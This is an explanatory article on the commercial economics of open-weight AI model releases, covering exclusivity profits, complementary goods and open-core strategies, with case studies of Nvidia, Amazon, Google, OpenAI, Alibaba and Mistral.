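# How commercial incentives shape which frontier AI developers release open model weights

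## What a developer gives up by releasing model weights

Frontier developers, meaning companies that train models at or within about a year of the best available capability, differ in how they let other people use their models. A model's weights are the many billions of numbers that are adjusted during training until the model predicts its training text well. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model and alter it. Some developers keep the file and sell access to the model, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with their strongest models. Others, including DeepSeek and Moonshot in China, post the file where anyone can download it. Training is expensive, so giving the weights away needs an economic explanation, and much of it lies in what else the developer sells.

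Customers of a closed model send text over the internet to machines that the developer or a partner runs, and get a reply the same way. Sellers usually charge by the token, a unit of text of roughly one word. In November 2025 OpenAI charged $1.25 per million tokens sent to GPT-5 and $10 per million tokens of reply, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). That price covers both the computing and the use of the model, which the buyer cannot get separately. The developer can also turn a customer away, filter requests, raise the price or retire the model.

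Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, most often from the website Hugging Face. Users can run the model on their own hardware or pay a hosting provider to run it for them. The developer earns nothing from either unless the licence requires payment.

Open source requires more than open weights, though people often use the terms interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI that also requires the training code and an account of the training data. Hardly any developer meets it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found no data recipe in any of sixteen notable open releases. Licences fall short too. According to the initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), only half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report carry a licence the initiative approves.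 Some developers also limit commercial use. The initiative sees these omissions and restrictions as a defect because users cannot fully audit or rebuild what they have downloaded. They also let the developer hold something back, since a competitor with the weights can sell the current model but does not learn how to train the next one.

### The release decision as one comparison

Take a model that a developer has already trained. Releasing the weights makes commercial sense when

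**G − C > E**

where E is the profit from exclusive access, G the indirect gains from release, and C the costs that release adds.

E is what the developer earns from a model as its only seller, minus what it could still earn from that model once anyone may host it, plus any sales the free model takes from the developer's other paid models. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model would bring in $100 million of profit if closed and $20 million if open, from customers who prefer to buy from its maker. E is then $80 million, and release has to earn the developer more than that elsewhere to be profitable overall.

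G is what the developer gains elsewhere, through more sales of chips, cloud computing or consulting, improvements that outsiders make, and a reputation that attracts engineers and customers. C covers documentation and support, testing for misuse that the developer won't be able to monitor later, and the help that release gives to competitors. Part of that help is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an essay by the software-industry analyst firm RedMonk, attributes some of US developers' reluctance to release weights to fear of distillation. Competitors can also distill a model through a paid service, so C includes only how much easier release makes it.

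The comparison leaves out the cost of training because the developer has already spent that money, whether or not it releases the model. RedMonk quotes Matt Garman, head of Amazon's cloud business, giving that cost as a reason not to release at all: "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." He said this at a 2025 conference, and a year later Amazon released the weights of a large model, Ergo. The cost of training does matter when a company decides whether to train another model, which it will not keep doing unless E or G covers the cost.

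Outsiders can observe very little of this. List prices are public and some platforms publish usage, but developers rarely publish profit by model. E also depends on what a closed model would have earned if it had been open, or an open model if it had been closed, which nobody can observe. G is part of the accounts for other products, where nobody can easily separate the chip sales or cloud contracts that a free model led to from those that would have happened anyway. A developer can count the staff time it spends on a release, but even the developer can do little more than guess how much the release helps competitors.

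Economists have nonetheless modelled the choice. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, writes the value of an open model of quality q as

V(q) = max over K of [ Π(q, K) + β · V(q + ψK + φK′) ]

Here K is the developer's own investment in the period, K′ is everyone else's, and ψ and φ set how much each adds to quality. Π is the current period's profit, and β discounts the future. Openness is attractive because of φK′, the improvement that comes from other people's work. Habibi then shows that a model slightly above the quality at which open and closed release are worth the same is worth more closed, and one slightly below it is worth more open. In the same economic model, a closed product loses value as the rival's quality rises. The proof holds only near the break-even point and assumes that one period's investment is small compared with the quality already built up, so it gives the direction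 of the effect but no estimate of where the threshold lies.

### Release is permanent, and competitors can sell the result

A developer that regrets releasing a model's weights can stop offering the file and put a stricter licence on the next version, but it cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded. RedMonk describes open-weight models as "not a genie that can be put back in a bottle". A developer can suspend access to a closed model after launch. In June 2026, a US export-control directive took effect three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. Anthropic suspended access and restored it on July 1, after the government lifted the controls, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026).

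Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot take them back and can only keep successors closed. If it waits, it can still release them later, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019 after nine months. A developer unsure about E or C therefore has a reason to wait even when its best estimate slightly favours release.

A developer that releases a model's weights loses control of the model's price. Hosting providers such as Together AI, Groq and Cerebras can all offer the identical model, and none of them has training costs to recover. They compete on speed and price, which pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* reports average prices from Nagle and Yue's data of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. That is a ratio of about eight to one, though Nagle and Yue's own summary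 gives one nearer six to one. Some of the difference must reflect quality and running costs, so it doesn't measure only what exclusivity adds.

A developer that releases a model's weights creates a market for hosting the model and then has to compete in it. The hosts' business is large. Fireworks, one such provider, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, about twice the volume that OpenAI's developer service handled at the end of March 2026, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026).

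### Usage and revenue

The most quoted measure of what developers give up comes from Mozilla. When it announced its 2026 report, Mozilla said open models account for "roughly a third" of real-world AI usage and 4% of revenue. The Open Source Initiative cites the same report but gives 20% for usage, along with the same 4% for revenue.

The lower estimate of open models' usage, 20%, is more consistent with their 4% share of revenue. Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers a single connection to many competing models, from May to September 2025. They found that closed models took about 80% of tokens and nearly 96% of revenue, which leaves open models with 20% and 4%. Mozilla's numbers match these and probably come from their study. At those shares, a closed token cost six times as much as an open one, which is the ratio Nagle and Yue report. If open models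 had a third of usage and 4% of revenue, the ratio would be twelve. The "third" may come from a different sample of OpenRouter traffic, since Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, traces the analysis to a dataset of 100 trillion tokens from that platform.

The evidence comes from one platform, OpenRouter, which has just under 1% of the market for running language models. People use OpenRouter to switch between models, so they are more willing than most to try an open one, as Nagle told Eastwood. The data also leave out chatbot subscriptions, a large part of what closed developers sell. Both would inflate the open share. But the data also omit models that companies run on their own machines, which only open weights allow, and this would understate the open share.

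The 4% figure measures revenue from open developers' models, and much of that revenue goes to hosting providers, so the developers themselves earned less than 4%. The other 96% can't be treated as revenue they gave up, because a developer that kept a middling model closed would have had fewer users and no guarantee of being able to charge Anthropic's prices.

Lower prices may bring in little extra usage. *State of AI* (2026), a study of the 100-trillion-token dataset, found that across the models on OpenRouter, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more usage. Closed models drew the high-value tasks, and open models drew the cheap bulk work. But the more expensive models are mostly also the better ones, so this comparison probably understates how much price affects usage between models of equal quality.

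More recent figures suggest the same. Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a similar gateway between applications and models, and its monthly index shows open models gaining very fast during 2026. The June and July figures below come from Vercel, which called July's spending share the highest in the index's history. The August figures come from *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). The last column is calculated from the two shares.

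| Platform and period | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending | Price of a closed token relative to an open one | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May–Sept 2025 | about 20% | about 4% | about 6 times | Nagle and Yue |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | just under 4% | about 10 times | Vercel |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | nearly 9% | about 6 times | Vercel |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% | about 8 times | Vaughan-Nichols |

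By October the open share of tokens on Vercel had passed 70%, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026), so the 4% is already out of date on at least one platform. The price gap has not changed much, and each open-model token still sells for a small fraction of the closed price. Open models take a larger share of spending because people use them far more. Vercel calculates spending from list prices, which leaves out discounts, and its June figures count only four Chinese developers that serve their own models there.

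Open models' share of usage depends on the platform at least as much as on the date. In July 2026, they had 36% of tokens at Vercel but 7.3% at Databricks, a data-software company with a gateway for large businesses. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that their share at Databricks reached 30.9% by November. Databricks counts only traffic to models that it hosts itself. Nobody has a figure for the whole market, and these percentages mean very little unless the platform is named.

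### How far open models trail closed ones

Exclusive access to a model is worth most while no free model is as good, and that period is short. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes the best open model's score on a composite benchmark and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the gap was 93 days for the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the best American one, Amazon's Ergo. Developers may have stronger models that they have not released, which would make the true gap larger.

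Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, used its own index to put the average lag at four months for January to May 2026. It had found about three months in October 2025, so the gap has not been closing steadily. The gap is also wider for some skills, including cyber capabilities, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026. The UK government's AI institute had estimated four to seven months for the same field, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

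The profit from a closed model outlasts its lead of three or four months, so the developer has longer than that to earn back the cost of training. Nagle and Yue found that many customers paid for closed models even when an open one was cheaper and scored better on benchmarks. Switching those customers to open models would have cut average prices by more than 70%. Habit, the cost of adapting software to another model, distrust of Chinese suppliers and qualities that benchmarks miss could all explain this, but the data cannot separate them. E therefore remains substantial for a developer with established customers even after a free equivalent appears, while a newcomer has no such customers to lose.

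Developers can also keep part of E by releasing weights late. RedMonk finds that Chinese developers typically post weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American developers often take a hundred days or more, if they release them at all. It judges that the motive for delay is now more often commercial than safety-related. The general capability gap is also about a hundred days, so a leading model whose weights are released after that long has already had most of its time without a free equivalent.

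### Downloads by country

Downloads measure reach, which is part of G, but not income. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives the fullest count, covering about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face from November 2023 to March 2026. By the end of that period, Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. China had overtaken the United States only in the summer of 2025. The report assigns each model to the country where its developer is headquartered, so the figures do not show where the users are. They also do not show how many users there are, because automated systems download the same small model repeatedly, while a company that downloads a large model once and serves it to millions of customers adds only one download. Alibaba's Qwen family alone accounts for 942 million downloads, largely because of its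 small models.

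## Giving the model away to sell something else

A developer benefits from giving a model away when the people who use it then need something else the developer sells. Large language models take a lot of computing power to run, so the most likely products are chips and cloud computing. Companies that sell these are among the most prominent supporters of open weights.

### Complementary goods and strategic complements

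Two goods are complements when a lower price for one raises demand for the other. If flights to Miami get cheaper, more people fly there and need hotel rooms. Models and chips are also complements. A business that replaces an expensive model with a free one can afford to use it for more tasks, and every task runs on chips.

Complementary products are different from "strategic complements", a game theory term that *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1985) used for decisions where one firm's move makes a similar move by its rival more profitable. When one of two petrol stations on the same road cuts its price, the other usually does best to cut too. Their prices are strategic complements, even though drivers treat the two stations' petrol as substitutes.

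The argument about open models concerns complementary goods, so it would apply even to a chip company with no competitors in training models. It is harder to tell whether releases are also strategic complements, meaning that one developer's release makes release more attractive to others. When a rival gives away a good model, a developer can earn less by keeping its own closed, which favors release. But because users already have a free model, another one adds less to the demand for chips.

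### From free software to free models

Economists first made this argument about software. *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (Lerner and Tirole, 2002) is mostly about why programmers write code for free, but it also covers companies that release code they own. Lerner and Tirole argued that releasing code makes sense when the extra profit on a complementary product exceeds what the company would have earned by selling the code. This condition compares G with E but leaves out the added costs C.

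The programmer Joel Spolsky gave the idea its best-known form in *Strategy Letter V* (2002), an essay on his blog, Joel on Software: "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." A product becomes a commodity when many competitors sell interchangeable versions of it, which drives its price down towards cost. Spolsky used this to explain why large companies were paying for open-source software. IBM, for example, was becoming a consulting company, and consulting is a complement of business software.

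Two of the essay's examples went badly. Netscape gave away its web browser to sell server software, but that software did poorly and Netscape's later owner dropped it. Sun Microsystems sold computers but also promoted Java, a programming language whose programs could run on anyone's computer, which made Sun's own machines easier to replace. A chip company that releases model weights takes a similar risk, because customers can run the same weights on a competitor's chips.

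Later research applied the complements argument to software companies generally. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, cite Fosfuri, Giarratana and Luzzi's *The Penguin Has Entered the Building* (2008) for the point that companies use open source to strengthen demand for other things they sell.

Matthew Leisten, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, applied the argument to AI in *Open (?) AI* (2025). In the paper's economic model, one "founder" builds a general-purpose AI model. If the founder keeps it closed, it designs all the specialised versions itself and sells access to them. If the founder releases it, outside developers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) and run the resulting versions without paying. The founder then earns money only from a complementary service, such as hosting or partnerships with large businesses. According to Jamison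 and Yu's summary, release can be more profitable when that service earns enough and outsiders' applications bring it enough customers.

Outsiders respond to the lower price, but they also adapt the model. In November 2024 posts about an earlier draft, Leisten stressed that the founder gets to "outsource fine-tuning to an eager community of developers". Their work makes the model useful for tasks the founder would never have got round to, which brings in new users, some of whom will need the founder's service. The most profitable choice for the founder may not be best for everyone, though. Leisten found that open release tends to produce models that are too specialised, while closed sale tends to produce ones that are too general.

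Jamison and Yu estimated how much of the gain from openness comes later, using data on open-weight models on Hugging Face from developers including Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They found that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They attribute the remaining benefit to learning, because developers see what others build with a model and use that knowledge to improve the next one. If so, selling complementary products is only part of the reason for release, and perhaps the smaller part.

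Jamison and Yu's estimate rests on strong assumptions. They had no direct data on what openness costs, so they inferred the costs by assuming developers had chosen the most profitable degree of openness. They measure the later benefit by how widely people adopt the next model, so it would include any cloud services or chips those people buy. Every model in the data has open weights, so the study compares more generous releases with less generous ones and doesn't cover the choice to keep a model closed.

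### The share of new demand a developer has to capture

A free model raises demand for computing in general, and the developer profits only from the part it sells itself. Release therefore pays when

**s × m × D > E + C**

where D is the extra spending on the complement, m the profit margin on it and s the share of it that the developer captures.

In an invented example, releasing a model would cost its developer $400 million in forgone profit and add $2 billion to the world's spending on computing, at a profit margin of 60%. For simplicity, C is zero. The extra spending produces $1.2 billion of profit for computing sellers as a whole, so the developer comes out ahead only if it captures more than a third of that profit.

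| Hypothetical developer | Share of new demand | Profit on new demand | Net effect of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant chip seller | 80% | $960 million | gain of $560 million |
| Large cloud company | 30% | $360 million | loss of $40 million |
| Small cloud company | 5% | $60 million | loss of $340 million |

The dominant chip seller releases the model, but neither cloud company does. Three large cloud companies with 30% each would gain a combined $1.08 billion if one of them released it, but each does better to wait for another to release it. The complements argument can therefore explain why a company welcomes open models without explaining why it would pay to train one.

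The result is sensitive to E. If the model were mediocre and would have earned only $40 million as a closed product, even the small cloud company would gain from releasing it.

D is the most doubtful number in any such calculation because it must include only spending that would not have happened otherwise. When a customer moves from a closed model to an open one that needs the same computing, the chip seller gains nothing. The *State of AI* study found a weak link between price and usage. If that link held across the whole gap between closed and open prices, moving to the open price would raise usage by only about a tenth. The true response is probably stronger, but closed models would seemingly have done a good part of the work now done on open ones.

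In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Habibi found that large technology companies were more likely than other businesses to release their models, as the complements argument would suggest. But Habibi's theory predicts that as a company's share of the applications that can use the model grows, its tendency to release rises and then falls. This may be because a company that already owns nearly all the applications has few outsiders left to learn from.

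### Nvidia

Nvidia is the real company closest to the dominant chip seller in the invented example. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to October 25, 2026, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. Its gross margin, the percentage of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 74.8%. At that margin, the market share needed in the example falls from a third to just over a quarter. Nvidia's share of the AI chip market is far above that.

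Open models also help Nvidia spread its sales across more customers. The largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products in the quarter, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing. Smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses bought $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Some of the largest buyers, including Amazon, design their own chips and may need fewer of Nvidia's in future. Most smaller clouds and ordinary businesses can't design their own, and open weights give them models to run on the chips they buy. Nvidia will need the customers, since its commitments to buy future supply rose from $279 billion to $390 billion. However, the sales figures don't separate chips used for open models from those used for closed ones, and the smaller clouds run both.

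In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open models, for $12.93 billion. At Nvidia's gross margin, about $17 billion of additional sales, roughly 15% of one quarter's revenue, would cover that price. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and that "NVIDIA compute will not be required" to use it. Nvidia has little need to require it. As long as most buyers of AI chips choose Nvidia, anything that makes models easier to find and use will sell more of its chips. If competitors' chips caught up, Nvidia would lose more sales by keeping the promise.

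Nvidia trains and releases models too. A Letter a Day, an investor newsletter, puts Nvidia's investment in open-weight research at $26 billion, which is about a third of the company's operating income for a single quarter. The newsletter calls the strategy "layer defense," in which a company that is strong in one layer of an industry pays to make another layer cheap.

Nvidia's open models have not been among the best so far. In tests that Amazon (2026) published with its own model Ergo, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra solved 4.1% of a private set of coding tasks, against 65.4% for Ergo and 85.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Few customers would pay for a closed model with that score, so Nvidia gives up very little by releasing it. Nvidia has the clearest complement to sell, but it has therefore not had to make the difficult choice of whether to give away a model that people would pay for. It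 may have decided not to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models also run on its chips. It may also see little need to, because other developers' open models create the same demand for chips.

### Amazon

Amazon sells cloud computing and its own AI chips. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), released Ergo on December 1, 2026, and sells access to it through Bedrock, a service that offers models from many developers. Amazon says it released the weights because customers want the control that comes from running the model on their own hardware or adapting it with their own data. AWS also said that customers had asked specifically for an open-weight model from a US provider (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*).

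That request matters because Amazon could have hosted other companies' open models without spending anything on training. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Ergo on most of the public benchmarks Amazon published. Another free model adds demand only from customers the existing ones don't suit, such as businesses that refuse to use Chinese models.

Amazon would have made less from a closed Ergo than from a leading model, because Ergo would have been just another second-rank model for sale. On its private coding tasks, Ergo trailed both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 80.8%. The gap was much wider on the longest tasks, where Ergo scored 20.5% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 72.6%. The complements argument and Ergo's weakness both favoured release, so Ergo is poor evidence for the effect of either alone.

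Rival clouds can also sell computing for Ergo, which is the most serious objection to explaining the release by complements. Amazon has limited this problem in two ways, the first of which is the licence. Anyone may run Ergo, alter it and build it into a product without paying, according to KBY Technologies' *Amazon Ergo Open-Weight Model*. But a company that sells hosted access to the model needs a separate agreement with Amazon if its group's revenue passes $20 million in 12 months. Every large cloud company is above that level, so the clause raises s in the calculation above. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) concludes that the licence is generous but not open source.

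Amazon designed Ergo together with Trainium3SR, its new chip for running models. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that Ergo produces 2,200 tokens a second in a limited preview on that chip, compared with a little over 400 on the standard Bedrock service. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), found it unclear how easily customers could at first run the model on their own machines. Someone who downloads the weights may still find that the fastest way to use them is to rent Amazon's computers. Amazon therefore avoids Sun's mistake, at least until others adapt Ergo to their own chips. The advantage doesn't depend entirely on open weights, since Amazon also plans to tune its partners' models for Trainium3SR.

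None of this explains why Amazon published Ergo's weights. It could have kept the model closed, sold it only through Bedrock and earned all of the hosting revenue. Publishing the weights makes the rented version more attractive to customers who worry about depending on one supplier, because they can move the model to their own machines if Amazon raises the price or retires it. Amazon gives up some hosting revenue to gain customers who would otherwise have stayed away, and only Amazon can know whether that is worth it.

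### Clouds also profit from closed models

Cloud companies earn money from computing whether their customers choose open or closed models. AWS sells Anthropic's models through Bedrock, and Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. Some people who would have paid for Claude on Bedrock will use Ergo instead.

Amazon may gain or lose when customers switch from a closed model to an open one. At the prices Nagle and Yue found, customers pay about a sixth as much per token for an open model. Amazon keeps all of that payment, but it has to share what customers pay for a closed model with the model's developer. If Amazon's share was more than a sixth of the closed price, the switch lowers its revenue unless the customer uses the open model a good deal more. This calculation leaves out computing costs and the return on Amazon's investment in Anthropic. A free alternative also gives a cloud company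 bargaining power, because a closed developer that asks for too large a share can lose customers to it.

Microsoft has an even larger financial interest in closed models. It sells OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud service, and held about 27% of OpenAI after that company's restructuring in October 2025. If customers abandoned those models for free ones, Microsoft might sell more computing, but its stake would lose value. Microsoft has released small open models, such as the Phi family, but these do little to threaten sales of OpenAI's best models. As a cloud company, it benefits from a good supply of open models, which it can get by hosting those of other developers.

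### The July 2026 open letter

Microsoft has nonetheless publicly backed open weights. On July 24, 2026, it joined Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Dell, Mistral and others in signing *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Huang says he coauthored. The signatories ask US policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to widen access to computing. They accept that modified versions of open models are hard to trace, but argue that open models also help defenders against cyberattacks and let more people test for flaws.

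"How a company makes money can help predict its position on open-weight AI," according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Chip companies benefit from every additional model, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI make money by selling access to models that only they control. Many of the early signatories fit this pattern. Nvidia and Dell sell hardware, Microsoft and IBM sell cloud services, and Meta sells advertising.

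The pattern became less clear as more companies signed. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* first had 25 signatories. A later version has more than 250, including Amazon, the chipmakers AMD and Intel, and hosting providers such as Together AI and Fireworks. Google and OpenAI also signed, even though both keep their strongest models closed. Google at least sells cloud computing and designs its own chips. OpenAI makes most of its money by selling access to its models, so based on revenue alone, it would not be expected to sign.

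A company can sign the letter opposing restrictions on open weights while keeping all its own important models closed, and it may sign to keep the option of releasing one later. The letter is therefore much better evidence of which policies companies prefer than of what they will release. AMD has good reason to sign even without training any models, since its chips can run models that others paid to train.

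Anthropic was notably absent from the signatories. It sells access to closed models and has no chip or cloud business that would benefit from free ones, so its absence fits its commercial interests. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also argued that capable open models become harder to control because release is permanent. Either reason could explain why Anthropic did not sign, so its absence does not show how much each contributed.

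The signatories also claim that open weights increase competition among sellers of chips and cloud services, as well as among model developers. If they are right, Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft have endorsed a practice that will put downward pressure on their own prices. These companies can still benefit if demand grows by more than margins shrink, but the complements argument is strongest for a company whose product stays hard to replace.

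## Free smaller models alongside paid stronger ones: open core

A developer with no chips or cloud services to sell can still profit from a free model if some of its users later pay for something better. This is the open core strategy from software, in which a company gives away a useful base product and sells a better version or related services.

GitLab, which makes software for storing code and managing changes to it, is a well-known example. Anyone can run and modify its free Community Edition on their own servers. Subscribers get the same software with additions such as compliance reports. According to GitLab's public handbook, features that matter most to individual programmers go into the free version, and those that matter most to managers or executives go into a paid one. This lets programmers do their work without paying and gives the people who control budgets a reason to subscribe.

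An AI developer can't divide a model so neatly, because a model that writes good code for a student also writes good code for a bank. Developers therefore separate free from paid in other ways. Google gives away small models and sells access to its larger ones. Elon Musk's xAI gave away Grok 2.5, its best model of 2024, after newer versions had replaced it, according to Feedbagel's news summary *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Models Under Apache 2.0 License*. The Chinese developer Z.ai gives away even its strongest model and charges for running it or for installing it on a customer's own machines.

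Releasing the weights of an old flagship is the safest of these choices for the developer, but also the least useful. The best open models trail closed ones by three or four months, so a flagship released after a year comes out about eight months later than free models of similar quality. Few paying customers would switch to it by then, but it would also get little attention from potential customers.

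### How good the free model can be

A free model can take sales from its developer's own paid models, which is called cannibalisation. Those lost sales are part of E in the comparison G − C > E.

Suppose a company has 10,000 customers for its paid model and earns a margin of $100 on each. It then releases a smaller model for free. Eight percent of its customers find the free model good enough and stop paying, which costs the company $80,000. But the free model makes the company better known, and 1,200 new customers sign up for the paid one. They add $120,000, so the company ends up $40,000 better off.

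Now suppose the free model comes closer to the paid one in quality, and 20% of customers leave. The company loses $200,000. If the same 1,200 newcomers arrive, it is $80,000 worse off than before. In general,

**change in profit = m × (A − ℓ × N)**

where N is the number of existing customers, ℓ the share of them who leave, A the number of new customers and m the margin on each. Here the company breaks even when 12% leave.

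A better free model would probably also attract more newcomers, and 2,000 of them would cover the 20% loss. But if the free model were as good as the paid one, newcomers would have nothing to upgrade to, so A would collapse just as ℓ peaked. The developer should therefore make the free model good enough to attract attention but clearly worse than the paid one.

The gap should be wider for a developer with more paying customers. With 100,000 customers and the same 1,200 newcomers, the company would lose money if more than 1.2% of its customers left.

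Competitors' free models should narrow the gap between a developer's free and paid models. Some customers who would abandon a paid model for a free one have already switched to a competitor's. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that open models' share of tokens on Vercel rose eightfold between December 2025 and August 2026, and closed models would probably have processed some of those tokens otherwise. A developer loses little more by releasing a model no better than the free ones its customers can already get. Such a model also attracts fewer newcomers, so the best choice is probably to match the leading free models, as long as they are still well below the flagship.

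The number of newcomers is the hardest part to estimate, and it may be smaller for AI than for software. A company that upgrades from GitLab's free version keeps the same installation and data. But a company that has outgrown Google's free Gemma model has to switch models, and switching to Anthropic's Claude may take little more work than switching to Google's Gemini.

### Google and OpenAI

Google released Gemma 4 on April 2, 2026, while keeping Gemini 3 closed. Both came from the same research, and RedMonk notes that Google distils Gemma from Gemini. Gemma 4 comes in four sizes, from 2 billion to 31 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The smallest versions run on phones and the larger ones on workstations and servers, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing*. A phone app that must work offline can't use Gemini through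 Google's service, so Google loses no sale when the app's maker chooses Gemma.

Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use and is less restrictive than the licences of earlier versions. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) attributes the change to the licence's "well-understood terms" and reports more than 400 million downloads of Gemma models and over 100,000 modified versions. These figures don't show how many Gemma users later paid for Gemini. Google can also earn money from Gemma users by offering Gemma 4 on its cloud, which Seroter's *Introducing Gemma 4 on Google Cloud* (2026) announced on the day of release.

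In its notice to developers, Google wrote that the Gemma models "complement" its Gemini models. They may be complements in the economic sense for companies that start with Gemma and later need a stronger model, but they are substitutes for any task that both can do well.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on August 5, 2025, also under Apache 2.0. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Six months earlier, after the success of DeepSeek's open models, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman admitted that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI was apparently responding to the good free models that its customers could now get elsewhere.

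The larger gpt-oss model generally performed better than o3-mini, one of OpenAI's small paid models, and worse than o4-mini, a newer one. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss model with a process similar to o4-mini's, so the release was fairly generous. But two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5, which replaced o4-mini in ChatGPT. Whether or not OpenAI planned this, the paid models closest to gpt-oss in performance were about to become obsolete. Fortune also pointed out that OpenAI kept the training data and methods behind its most advanced models secret.

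In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that classify text according to a written safety policy. OpenAI does not appear to have released a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss. RedMonk's history of OpenAI's switches between open and closed release ends with gpt-oss, and OpenAI's list of releases from late September to early November 2026 includes only models that it sells, such as GPT-6.1 Sol. The gap between its free and paid models has therefore grown from a few months of progress to more than a year. An ageing free model takes hardly any sales from GPT-6, but it also won't attract many customers.

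Google and OpenAI both kept their free models well behind their flagships, which fits the cannibalisation argument but also fits other explanations. Small models cost less to train and suit people who want to run them on their own computers, so a developer might release only small ones even if it had no sales to protect. Concern about misuse could also lead a developer to hold back its strongest models. Altman's remark is somewhat better evidence for the commercial explanation, because DeepSeek's success changed what OpenAI's customers could get for free but did not make it any safer for OpenAI to release a model.

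### Alibaba

Alibaba runs China's largest cloud business and has released far more open models than Google or OpenAI. But for a long time it kept its strongest models closed. In April 2025 it released Qwen3 models of up to 235 billion parameters under the Apache 2.0 license. It sold Qwen2.5-Max (January 2025) and Qwen3-Max (September 2025) only as services.

Alibaba changed this policy with Qwen 3.8-Max in 2026. RedMonk reports that it released a version with 27 billion parameters under Apache 2.0 and one with 2.4 trillion under a licence that restricts commercial use. People can now download Alibaba's strongest model, but the licence prevents some of the commercial use that Alibaba used to prevent by keeping the weights private.

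Alibaba can also afford to lose more model sales to its free versions than a company that sells only models. RedMonk thinks Alibaba and Google have developed models more aggressively than Amazon and Microsoft partly to bring business to their clouds. A customer who stops paying for Qwen as a service may rent Alibaba's computers to run the free version. In the invented example, suppose each of the 2,000 departing customers still brought in $50 of margin from computing. The company would lose only $100,000 on them, and the release would make $20,000 instead of losing $80,000.

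### Mistral

The French developer Mistral also used to separate its free and paid models by size. In 2025 it gave away Mistral Small under Apache 2.0 but did not publish the weights of the stronger Mistral Medium 3. Businesses had to pay to use Medium 3, whether as a service or on their own machines. Now anyone can download Mistral's flagship, Mistral Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters.

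Mistral released a preview of Large 4 on October 6, 2026, through its API, which lets other companies' software use the model. It planned to publish the weights on October 27, after testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). It published them two days late, after three weeks of extra training that improved the model's coding and cyber defence scores (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Mistral therefore withheld the weights for just over three weeks after the preview, much less than the hundred days or more that American developers often wait.

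Mistral wrote that open release gives organisations the power to "own, customize, and control their AI". It promotes this as sovereign AI, meaning AI that a government or company can run without depending on a foreign supplier. Customers who want that are partly paying for access to the weights. But Mistral could have shared the weights privately with paying customers, so this demand doesn't fully explain why it published them.

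Mistral Large 4 has a stricter licence than its predecessor, which Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) found listed under Apache 2.0. Under the new terms, described in KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), companies may use the model internally, alter it and build it into products they sell. But a company that sells hosted access to models, or has an affiliate that does, needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use, whatever its size. The boundary between a product and hosted access is unclear when customers can type almost any request, because the licence does not define when a customer has "meaningful control" over what goes into the model.

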